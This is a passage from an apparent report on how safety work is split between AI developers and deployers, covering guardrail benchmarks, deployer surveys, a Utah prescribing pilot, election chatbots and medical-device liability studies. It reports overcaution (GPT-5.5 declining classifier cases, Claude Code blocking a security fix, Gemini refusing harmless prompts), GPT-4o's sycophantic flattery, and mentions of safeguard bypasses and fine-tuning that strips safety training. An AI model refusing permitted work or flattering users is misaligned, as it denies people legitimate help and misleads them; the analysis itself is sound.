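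But the guardrails also did poorly on harms they were built to catch, such as violence and weapons. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34, although its makers had reported 0.94 on their own test. ShieldGemma scored 0.55, compared with a published 0.83, and AEGIS scored 0.58, compared with 0.76. A deployer that relied on the published scores would have expected far more protection than it got.

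Gehrmann and colleagues also explain why small false alarm rates matter. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 legitimate requests for each malicious one, even if it catches every attack. ShieldGemma with the added risks would block more than 3,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

The Bloomberg study shows how far general guardrails fall short in finance, but it did not build a financial guardrail, so it does not show how much tailoring would help. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank trained a guardrail for finance, medicine and law, fields in which jargon can disguise harmful questions. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how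 to hide haircuts is asking for help with misleading accounts.

On 2,275 test items, ExpGuard's F1 score was 93.3 out of 100 on users' questions, against 84.4 for the best general guardrail. On models' answers it scored 92.7, against 87.2 for the best general one. Several widely used moderation services scored close to zero. Despite its specialisation, ExpGuard did about as well as the best general guardrail on general work.

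Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without its specialised examples. Its score on questions fell by 8 points, to 85.3, but its score on answers fell by only 0.7 points, to 92.0. General training was therefore almost enough for judging answers, but not for judging questions. This may be because the harm is explicit in an answer but only implied in a short technical question. If so, a deployer could rely on a general guardrail to check answers and spend its own money on checking questions.

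This comparison is fairer than the one with other companies' guardrails, because only the training data changed. But the same process generated the specialised training examples and most of the test, which probably inflates the specialised version's score. People with banking experience checked the financial items, but no doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal ones.

ExpGuard also gives some idea of the work needed to build a tailored safeguard. The team collected about 766,000 candidate terms from Wikipedia, which software and three human reviewers cut to 2,646. AI models then wrote and labelled the examples, 19,907 of which were used in training alongside 36,746 general ones. Choi and colleagues say this costs much less than hiring experts to write everything, but they give no prices. They have released the guardrail, data and code, so a second bank doesn't have to repeat the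 work. This is an example of the pooling described earlier, with a university and a bank acting as the vendor.

General guardrails can also enforce some rules well and others poorly. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several against 27 sets of rules based on the European Union's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 averaged an F1 score of 0.48, but its scores on individual sets ranged from 0.05 to 0.82. Its predecessor averaged 0.13, so a newer version of a shared safeguard can perform much better without any work by deployers. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 0.28, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety averaged almost zero.

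### One classifier for many written policies

A compromise between the two approaches is a shared classifier that takes each deployer's written policy as input. The developer or a vendor would pay to train it, and the clinic's supplier would only have to write its rules. In the break-even formula, this moves much of the cost of a tailored precaution into the shared cost. But it works only if the classifier applies the rules it receives.

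*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and specialist advice. The classifier had to list every rule a conversation broke. The easiest policies contained about 16 rules that applied separately. Harder ones had about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, such as a duty to obtain written consent in certain circumstances. The hardest expressed similar rules in invented terms, so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge of safety.

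The table gives the share of cases in which each model identified every broken rule and no others. GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose OpenAI model, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120B is an open OpenAI model designed to apply written policies.

| | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
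| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures understate how well the models would do in many products. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a model that found only five of them got no credit. A clinic that only wants to stop bad summaries may not care which rules a summary broke. On a more forgiving measure, GPT-5.5's list differed from the correct one by about 10% when the rules were separate, 15% when they had exceptions and 31% when they used invented terms. Real policies also don't use invented terms, although a firm's own definitions can be unfamiliar to a model.

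The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% shows how much the result depends on preparation. Before gpt-oss-safeguard-120B judged one rule at a time, the researchers had worked out which exceptions and conditions went with each rule. A deployer would have to do that sorting itself and run the classifier about 29 times per conversation instead of once. The extra policy work and computing would offset some of what the deployer saves by using a shared classifier.

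GPT-5.5 also declined to judge 7.9% of the cases, more than any other model in the study, and Zhang and colleagues left those cases out of its scores. xAI's Grok 4.3 declined only 0.2%. A deployer that builds its own safeguard on a general model can therefore inherit that model's false refusals. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the cheapest of the ten general models to run and came within five points of GPT-5.5 on the study's main measure, which gives credit for near matches.

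A classifier can also reach the right verdict without using the policy. *LPG* (2026) checked for this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting that rule from the policy and running the classifier again. The verdict should then have changed to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier made for applying written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. A small general model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard's specialised training seems to have taught it what usually counts as a violation, which doesn't help a deployer whose rules are unusual. The Bloomberg researchers met much the same problem when they added financial risks to general guardrails.

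Checking text against a policy can be fast. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a classifier that first selects the relevant branch of a policy and then judges the text against it. It correctly judged whether the text was safe in 93.7% of 7,033 cases. The whole process took 240 milliseconds on average, and a single safety verdict takes only a fraction of that time. In a test with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, a related check took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model trained as a judge. The accuracy figure cannot be compared with those from SafePyramid, because judging text safe or unsafe is much easier than listing every rule it breaks.

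A deployer taking the tailored precaution therefore has to write the policy and test whether the classifier follows it. The deletion check is an inexpensive way to start testing.

### An experiment to measure transferability

These tests measure coverage and errors better than total cost. They use different scales, from vulnerabilities per million attempts to exact lists of broken rules, and they treat trivial and fatal mistakes alike. Few run a shared and a tailored safeguard on the same task, and none records the monetary cost of both. Their results can suggest values for the share of harm a safeguard stops and for its false refusals, but not for the other terms in the break-even formula. The tests also do not measure transferability, on which Tsoy's results for the developer's best investment depend heavily.

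A first estimate would need little new data. Researchers could retrain ExpGuard with none, a quarter, half or all of its general examples, combined with the same fractions of its specialised ones, making 16 versions. For each amount of general training, they would find how many specialised examples the guardrail needed to reach a given error rate in medicine, finance or law. The reduction in that number is how many specialised examples the general training saved.

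Transferability follows from how the saving grows. Leaving aside the safety a model has before any extra training, Tsoy's formula implies

ρ = log(*S*₂/*S*₁) / log(*n*₂/*n*₁)

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the savings from *n*₁ and *n*₂ units of general work. If quadrupling the general work doubles the saving, ρ is 0.5. If it raises the saving by only 15%, ρ is about 0.1. Results that did not fit any single ρ would be informative too, because they would mean that the formula itself is wrong for that task.

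A fuller experiment would use real products, such as the clinic's summary tool, a brokerage assistant and a shop's chatbot. A developer would supply versions of one model that differed only in how much general safety work they had received. Researchers would randomly assign the versions to teams of engineers, each with a fixed budget for tailored precautions, including human review. Specialists not involved in the training would write both harmful and ordinary test cases and put a price on each kind of mistake. The researchers would also record staff time, computing and the value of legitimate requests refused.

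Experiments would need to test each product under at least four conditions: no safeguards, the shared safeguard alone, the tailored one alone, and both together. Testing both together would show how much they overlap, which is only an assumption in the break-even calculations.

In a second round, the teams would choose their own budgets. Each team would earn more for a safer product, with its spending deducted. This would test Tsoy's prediction that deployers spend less when they receive a safer model, which can't be tested with fixed budgets.

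Such an experiment would suit frequent mistakes better than rare disasters. Researchers would need about 235,000 test cases for each version of the model to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000. That is feasible when software can mark the answers, but not when a doctor has to read every summary.

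## Observation: who does the safety work in deployed AI products

Controlled tests measure what a safeguard catches once installed. To learn who installs safeguards in real products, researchers have to ask the people who build those products or observe the products in use.

### What deployers do themselves

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked software developers how they handle safety when they build on a pre-trained model, which somebody else has already trained for general tasks. They interviewed 16 people for about an hour each and surveyed another 86. They also sorted 874 cases by type of failure. The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems.

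The interviewees described these practices, among others:

| Practice | Interviewees (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Testing the model's safety | 14 |
| Adjusting the model or system repeatedly to make it safer | 11 |
| Collecting users' feedback on safety | 9 |
| Relying on AI companies to follow good safety practice | 8 |
| Filtering what goes into or comes out of the model | 7 |
| Reviewing information about the model | 5 |
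| Working out what is sensitive for their own users | 3 |

Half of the interviewees trusted the companies that supplied their models, often because of those companies' reputations. But 14 did their own testing, so at least six did both. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety from the developer removes one unit of the deployer's work. The interviews suggest that developers' and deployers' safety work overlaps more than that, but they can't test the prediction, because nobody gave the same deployer a safer model and checked whether it did less work.

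The last row is surprising, since a deployer's main advantage over the developer is knowing its own users. The interviewees answered open questions, so some may have done this work without mentioning it. A few clearly used their local knowledge. One was building speech recognition for children in rural areas and worked with local organisations to collect recordings of their accents. Another masked bank customers' details before the data reached the model.

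The quality of testing varied widely. One interviewee picked some questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe, while others combined automated measures with human review of live data. One deployer ran Llama Guard, a guardrail that Meta gives away, on the model's output, so it paid to fit the guardrail to its product but not to develop it.

Sixteen people are too few for precise figures. Even if Gao and colleagues had chosen them at random, the true share relying on AI companies could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. But they wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and 13 turned up for interviews. They also interviewed five people from their own contacts, and discarded two of the 18 interviews. People who give safety little thought were probably less likely to accept an invitation.

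In the survey, 27% of respondents gave testing a low priority when the concern was misuse of their product, compared with 16% when it was the model's own behaviour. Yet misuse is common in the incident database. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes trusting a system too much, played a part in 31% of the incidents, and malicious use in 28%. Unreliable models played a part in half. (An incident can have several causes.)

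A deployer is often well placed to prevent irresponsible use, because it decides what the product is for. In one typical case from the database, a company automated layoffs without human oversight, and improving the model would not have added that oversight. But the database depends on what people submit and what journalists cover, so it can't show how often each kind of failure happens. It also doesn't record which firm could have prevented an incident most cheaply.

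Most respondents agreed with each of the 11 difficulties the survey listed. The most common complaint was that models are hard to interpret (87%), while 74% agreed that they lacked money and time. On average, respondents agreed most strongly about a shortage of staff (83%) and poor documentation of models and datasets (84%). Developers could improve the documentation once for all their customers, which would reduce the cost of every tailored precaution that depends on it, much as the developer's flags did in the clinic example.

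The survey is more informative about products like the shop's chatbot than about the clinic's summary tool. Only about 9% of respondents described a system whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage to property or the environment. Gao and colleagues also did not study AI agents, where one model's mistake can become another model's input.

### What developers provide and customers can change

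The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has described the safeguards its members use or are researching. Members train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers on prompts and answers, and restrict who can use certain abilities. The forum says some safeguards, such as classifiers and user monitoring, may also suit firms that build on a model.

Its account covers three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human control. A missing allergy in a clinical summary is none of these, but a deployer that reads about thousands of hours of safety testing could easily assume that some of it covered the failures its own users will meet. Members also do safety work outside these areas, so the account does not show everything they provide.

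Deployers can also weaken the safeguards they receive. The forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. So a deployer that downloads a model and trains it further partly controls whether the developer's safeguard remains in place.

A developer can reduce the tradeoff between coverage and fit by building a safeguard once and letting customers with a good reason change its settings. The forum's members do this partly through tiered access, which lets verified users do things that others cannot.

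In the break-even example, false refusals cost an average of $5,000 in each of 10,000 deployments. Suppose the entire cost falls on 500 security and biology firms, which lose $100,000 each. An exemption that costs $5,000 in paperwork and vetting would save each firm a net $95,000. But the firm would also lose the safeguard, which removes 60% of the expected harm. If the expected harm without the safeguard is $100,000 per firm, that protection is worth $60,000, so the exemption still produces a net gain of $35,000 per firm.

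At an expected harm of $1 million, the lost protection is worth $600,000, and the exemption does more harm than good unless vetting can identify firms whose expected harm is less than about 16% of the average. Adjusting safeguards for dangerous abilities requires verification, because an attacker can claim to be a security firm as easily as a real one can.

Developer safeguards can also block legitimate work. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, an engineer, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for security weaknesses in a product he was working on. It found an oversight that one line of code would fix, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions for cybersecurity work, but techtipsy complains that applicants must show identity documents, wait several business days and give up any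 special terms on how long Anthropic keeps their data. They may still be turned down.

One angry post doesn't show how often this happens, but it points to a gap in the exemption scheme. A security company can spread the cost of an application over years of work, while an engineer with one line to fix will probably not apply. In the example above, an exemption would not be worthwhile for any firm that loses less than $5,000 to false refusals. The developer would need a cheaper way to establish context for these customers, such as proof that they control the software they want to repair.

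### A prescribing service in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

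Each physician review costs money, and Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month. If a review took three minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour (both invented figures), it would cost $7.50, more than a month's subscription at that price. Reviewing every patient indefinitely would therefore be difficult. The pilot replaces the review with experience gained from 500 patients, on the assumption that this is enough to reveal what might go wrong.

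They are enough for common errors but not for rare ones. The table shows the chance that at least one error has appeared, if each patient receives one prescription and the physician notices every mistake:

| Patients reviewed | Error in 1 of 100 prescriptions | Error in 1 of 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

The short list helps with the errors that review misses, because the model can't prescribe a drug that is not on the list, however badly it fails. The list is a durable precaution, but it is also closely tailored to this pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added two other pilots at the same time, one for refilling prescriptions and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. The list is made up of acne creams, so it is no use in either of them.

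The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month contract between Nolla and two state bodies. It commits Nolla to the safety measures in its own proposal and makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. People physically injured by the system can still sue under any law the state has not waived.

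No separate model developer is a party to the contract. If Nolla rents its model, it would have to recover any loss through its own agreement with the developer. This resembles Calabresi and Hirschoff's two-step arrangement, in which the firm that pays the victim can then pursue the cheapest avoider. But the contract is not evidence that Utah compared the two firms' costs. Nolla was the natural party to bind because it had applied for the exemption from the usual rules.

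### Safeguards that do not reach every product

Questions about voting are hard for a shared safeguard to handle because the right answer depends on where the voter lives. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines, polling places and candidates differ by state, county and even precinct, and change with every election.

In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* criticised the answers that Meta's Llama 2 model gave to election questions. A Meta spokesman replied that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that Meta's own public chatbot referred most of the same questions to election authorities. When Proof News asked what Meta advised those developers to do, he pointed to a guide for responsible use, which did not mention elections and warned that safeguards could make a model perform worse. Meta had therefore built the safeguard into its own product without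 giving developers the safeguard or specific advice on building one.

This affects whether a shared safeguard is worth building, because *N* in the break-even formula counts only the deployments that the safeguard reaches. In the earlier example, the developer needed 800 deployments to recover its $20 million. A developer with 10,000 customers would fall short if the safeguard were off by default and only 500 customers switched it on.

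Even an active safeguard may miss important local facts. In Anthropic's own tests before the midterm elections, two Claude models searched the web for current information on 92% and 95% of questions about the elections. These figures don't measure whether the models found the right answers.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) tested six chatbots for the *Washington Post* with addresses in every American county. Across more than 3,000 voter guides, the chatbots often cited websites that were wrong and seemed to contain AI-written text. They failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply reliable election data, but Schaul and Duncan found that these had not prevented serious errors.

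A developer can avoid such errors by giving fewer direct answers. In February 2026, according to CyberScoop, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election questions in its private browsing mode and showed only links. The change came between two rounds of a study, so the rounds in effect tested different products. Showing only links protects voters from invented candidates, but users lose direct answers. A deployer with good data for a single county could still answer directly.

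A specialist can gather the data for everyone. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* describes a service in which researchers collect and check voting information from local election offices, then supply it to technology companies in a standard form, so the offices no longer have to build a separate connection to each company. This is an example of the pooling of tailored precautions described earlier. However, Democracy Works is describing its own service, and the *Post*'s results suggest that access to good data is not enough if a chatbot uses a bad website instead.

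### One change for every user

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented example of a failure shared by many users. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and encouraged questionable or impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

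A central repair can hardly be much faster. If 10,000 deployers had each run their own copy of the faulty model, many would still have been using it weeks later. But OpenAI did not find the fault before release. Its release checks did not test for sycophancy, and although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, the other results looked good. The problem became clear only when the public reacted. The party that can repair a fault most cheaply may therefore need others to notice it, which makes deployers' monitoring useful beyond their own products.

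Stricter safeguards can also fail everywhere at once. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an August 2026 update made Google's Gemini app refuse harmless requests for creative writing and a question about converting a document's format. The site is anonymous and relies largely on users' posts, so this is weak evidence of how many people the change affected.

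The most expensive known case of a developer applying one rule to everyone began with a government order. On 12 June 2026, the United States told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method find only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

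The order did not cover American users. The Free Press Journal reports that they lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. The developer could block the people covered by the order only by also refusing everyone else, which the break-even formula counts as false refusals. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using the model.

Some deployers could have checked users' nationality better than Anthropic could. An employer may already hold records of its employees' nationality, and a bank usually has to establish who its customers are, but a shop with a chatbot on its website knows no more about its visitors than Anthropic does. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own nationality checks.

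The models' phased return also suggests that knowledge of individual customers was valuable. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the government first let American organisations it considered trustworthy use Mythos. It lifted most of the remaining restrictions about a week later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that wider access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

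Anthropic tightened its safeguards as part of the return. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that Fable 5 would now route some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is better for the customer than an outright refusal, since they still get an answer. But a programmer who pays for the newer model and receives the older one's work is still worse off, which is another drawback of a shared safeguard that a count of refusals would miss.

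### Who pays, and what an avoided harm costs

These cases show several parties contributing to shared safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested its safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. Public bodies did some of the work on a safeguard for a commercial product. This is close to the subsidy Tsoy recommends, although nobody has published what each party contributed.

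Developers' safeguards also burden customers. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable to study and block attacks, and it admits that this is a real drawback in its dealings with customers. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules may have to change its own procedures or choose another model. Anthropic's safety budget would not include that expense, so even a complete account of developers' spending would understate the cost of their safeguards.

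To compare a developer's precaution with a deployer's, a court or regulator would need to know what each pays to avoid one harm:

cost per avoided harm = added cost of the precaution / (harms without it − harms with it)

Company statements sometimes disclose part of what precautions cost, such as hours of testing. Surveys record which precautions people say they take, but not what they cost. Incident databases contain some of the harms that happened despite precautions. None of these sources shows how many harms would have happened without the precautions, so an absence of incidents could mean either that a safeguard prevented every accident or that the danger never existed.

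Deployers that already have people checking an AI system's work could collect better figures at little extra cost. In the first stage of the Utah pilot, for example, physicians see every prescription before approving it, so the number they correct is a direct count of the errors that the review caught. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already requires reporting and evaluation, and Nolla may share patients' records with outside auditors after removing identifying details.

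Suppose each review costs $7.50, as before, and physicians correct 4 of the first 100 prescriptions. Each correction then costs about $188. If they would correct only 1 in 1,000, each correction would cost $7,500, and a regulator would have to weigh that against the harm done by the wrong acne cream. Repeating the exercise with a safer model would show how much of the physicians' work the developer could replace, if Nolla kept the same list of treatments and kind of patients.

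## Natural experiments: how liability changed innovation in other industries

AI products are too new for researchers to measure how a change in liability affects ten years of research. Older industries provide evidence because liability has sometimes changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to research. Economists treat such a change as a natural experiment and compare the products it affected with similar ones it did not. Most of the evidence concerns American medical devices, and much of it comes from Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School.

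### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it, but years later the implants began to break up and damage bone. Facing many lawsuits, Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer in the implants and, unlike Vitek, could afford to pay.

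*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and that DuPont's total revenue from these implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or over $61,000 per lawsuit. In the same period, patients with silicone breast implants sued the companies that had supplied the silicone.

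For decades, DuPont had sold materials to device makers and warned them to judge for themselves whether the materials suited medical use. In January 1993, it told customers that it would stop supplying makers of permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that stayed asked customers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and to prove that they could pay.

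Galasso and Luo explain the exit with a simple model. A supplier sells one material to implant makers, who would each pay between 0 and 1 for a unit, and to a much larger group of other buyers. Without liability, it charges implant makers 0.5, and half of them buy. If each unit sold for implants brings an expected legal cost of 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once the legal cost exceeds 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier stops selling to them. If implants are 1% of its market, the supplier loses 1% of its profit by leaving, while the implant makers lose an essential material.

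### How far implant patenting fell behind

To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo counted patent applications from 1985 to 1995 in about 2,700 narrow subclasses of medical devices. They searched the patents' text for implant-related terms and classified a subclass as implants if at least 80% of its patents concerned them. They left out jaw and breast implants, since patients and surgeons might have turned against those products whatever the suppliers did. The remaining implants, such as heart valves and artificial bones, depended on the same suppliers but had not failed in the same way.

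The table shows average patents per subclass per year. The figures for 1985–1989 follow from the study's other averages.

| | 1985–1989 | 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Implant subclasses | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Other device subclasses | 1.17 | 2.06 |

Implant patenting grew, but more slowly than patenting in the other subclasses. If implant subclasses had gained as many patents as the others, they would have reached 1.54 a year. The study's main result is that the actual figure was 36% lower.

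However, the percentage depends on that comparison. Implant subclasses started smaller, so gaining the same number of patents would have meant growing much faster in percentage terms. If they had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached about 1.14, and the shortfall would be 14%. Two of the study's alternative models, which use proportional changes, estimate declines of 15% and 27%. Counting FDA applications for high-risk devices instead of patents gives a decline of about 50%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out 36%. All these measures show a decline, but its size is uncertain.

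The timing fits the explanation. The two groups moved together before 1990, and the gap between them then widened each year as more suppliers left. By 1995, it was about four times its 1990 size.

Foreign firms sold implants in the same American market, so they faced similar lawsuits and worries among patients, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. After 1990, their implant patenting fell behind by about 0.11 patents per subclass per year, compared with 0.45 for American firms. Part of this difference arises because American firms had more patents to begin with. But Galasso and Luo also found no significant decline in foreign applicants' implant patents in Britain, France and Germany, and American hospitals did not perform fewer implant operations relative to other procedures. The loss of suppliers therefore seems to explain much of the decline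 in implant patenting.

Patenting in the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont. The suppliers' research depended on sales to their other customers, and the implant market was too small to affect it. In the version published in the *American Economic Journal*, Galasso and Luo (2022) also found a large decline in implant innovation and no significant effect on polymers.

### What the missing devices were worth

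In the 2019 draft, Galasso and Luo also estimate the value of the lost devices, for hip and knee replacements, pacemakers and cardiac catheters. They took another study's estimate of how much patients, hospitals and manufacturers gain when doctors have one more device to choose from, and multiplied it by the number of procedures and the number of lost devices. The result is $20.3 billion a year if every hospital considers every new device, or $11.9 billion after adjusting for the share of hospitals that typically do so. Using the lowest share for any high-risk device, 20%, they get $4.1 billion, which they give as a minimum.

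The $4.1 billion estimate is a minimum only with respect to how many hospitals consider a device. It uses the 50% fall in FDA applications, and a 36% fall would reduce it to about $2.7 billion. Catheters account for about 70% of the total, so an error in that category would change the estimate substantially. The estimate also does not fully subtract the injuries that the missing devices might have caused, and Vitek's implant showed that a promising new device can injure patients. Galasso and Luo call the figures illustrative. The figures are evidence that the loss may have been in the billions, but not that society was worse off overall.

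### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a supplier of raw materials or components leave a lawsuit early if it had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material was not defective. In the next 18 years, five cases tested the Act, and the supplier won each time.

Implant patenting by American firms began to recover soon after the Act, and within four or five years it had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It did not rise above that level, as it would have if firms had merely postponed their inventions, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the innovation was lost rather than delayed. They are more cautious about what caused the recovery, because device makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better protection by contract. The statistical evidence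 for a change after 1998 is also weaker than the evidence for the earlier decline.

Common law already protected most suppliers of materials that were not defective, which is why DuPont kept winning the lawsuits over Vitek's implants. The Act mainly made it cheaper for such a supplier to prove that it was not responsible. DuPont was also unlikely to be the cheapest cost avoider, since it sold a general material and did not design the implant. The study is therefore good evidence about lawsuits against a supplier that could do little to prevent the harm, but much weaker evidence about liability for one that could have prevented it cheaply.

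### When users are liable

Reducing liability can also reduce innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell when American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Many states capped "non-economic" damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced, removed or otherwise changed such caps, which made it possible to compare patenting in the same state with and without one.

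In their 2016 draft, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in place, a loss of about four patents a year for a typical state with 28. Patenting of non-medical measuring instruments showed no such effect, which suggests that the states with caps had not simply become less inventive.

As in Hay and Spier's model, liable users will pay for safety. Suppose an injury costs a surgeon $500,000 in damages, lost time and reputation. A new monitor reduces the chance of injury from 3 in 1,000 operations to 1 in 1,000, so it saves the surgeon an average of $1,000 per operation. If a cap on damages halves the cost of an injury, the monitor saves only $500. A company that needs $700 per operation to develop and supply the monitor would do so only without the cap.

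In theory, a cap can also increase innovation. Suppose a new technique is worth an extra $600 per operation to the surgeon but increases the risk of injury by 2 in 1,000. Without a cap, the extra liability of $1,000 would deter the surgeon from using it. With the cap, the extra liability is only $500, so the surgeon adopts it. Galasso and Luo show that a cap is more likely to reduce innovation where existing treatments are risky, because more of the demand there is for safer alternatives.

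Their data fit this prediction. The decline was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in dentistry and optics. It was also concentrated among patents of middling quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The caps had no clear effect on the most cited patents, so the loss to patients was probably smaller than the 14% decline suggests.

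The effect was mostly local, which is puzzling because manufacturers sell devices across the country. Galasso and Luo attribute much of this local effect to practising doctors, who invent many devices themselves and respond to the law where they work. AI deployers may not have the same influence on the technology they buy. A liable clinic can pay more for a safer model, but it cannot retrain a rented model the way a surgeon might redesign an instrument.

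Demand for safety can also rise without any change in the law. In late 2009, the press reported that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* compares patents and FDA clearances for radiation devices with those for other devices before and after the news. Manufacturers developed more technology for reducing radiation risk and also brought out more new products overall.

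This supports the idea that worried customers encourage safety research, but it does not isolate their influence. According to Galasso and Luo's *Online Appendices* (2020), the FDA also began to take much longer to approve radiation devices than other devices. Manufacturers may therefore have been responding partly to a stricter regulator.

### When manufacturers are liable

The oldest large study in this field, by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), compared research spending at large American manufacturers in the 1980s with the cost of their own liability insurance. According to *Punishing Robots*, a chapter on liability and AI by Galasso and Luo (2019), the study found that firms with higher liability costs generally spent more on research relative to their size. The relationship turned negative only where liability costs were very high. The positive relationship came mainly from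 research on products rather than production methods, which fits the idea that firms were designing safer products.

This comparison between firms was not a natural experiment, so liability may not have caused the extra research. A firm that makes complex and dangerous products may need both more insurance and more research. Still, the turning point may explain how moderate liability could encourage research while a case like DuPont's discouraged it.

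Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied what happens once patients sue a manufacturer. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of these firms faced a total of 37 mass litigations, which included 215,483 cases. In years without litigation, these firms applied to the FDA to sell a new product in an affected category about 37% of the time. During litigation, that rate fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%.

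The defendants launched fewer new products only in the category under litigation, where other firms slowed down about half as much. The decline was long because litigation lasted seven years on average, and new products did not return to their earlier rate until about two years after it ended. Firms may have launched fewer products partly because patients' lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. Patenting did not fall, so firms seem to have kept inventing while they held back new products.

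A product that injures many people may attract lawsuits and also be hard to replace, in which case litigation would not cause the delay. Galasso and Luo checked this in two ways. The first relied on a database, hidden from the public, in which the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems from 1999 to 2019. Only public reports made lawsuits more likely, so some firms escaped lawsuits for reasons unrelated to how many problems their devices had. The second relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision that shielded devices from many state lawsuits if they had passed the FDA's strictest review. Both comparisons confirmed that litigation slows new products.

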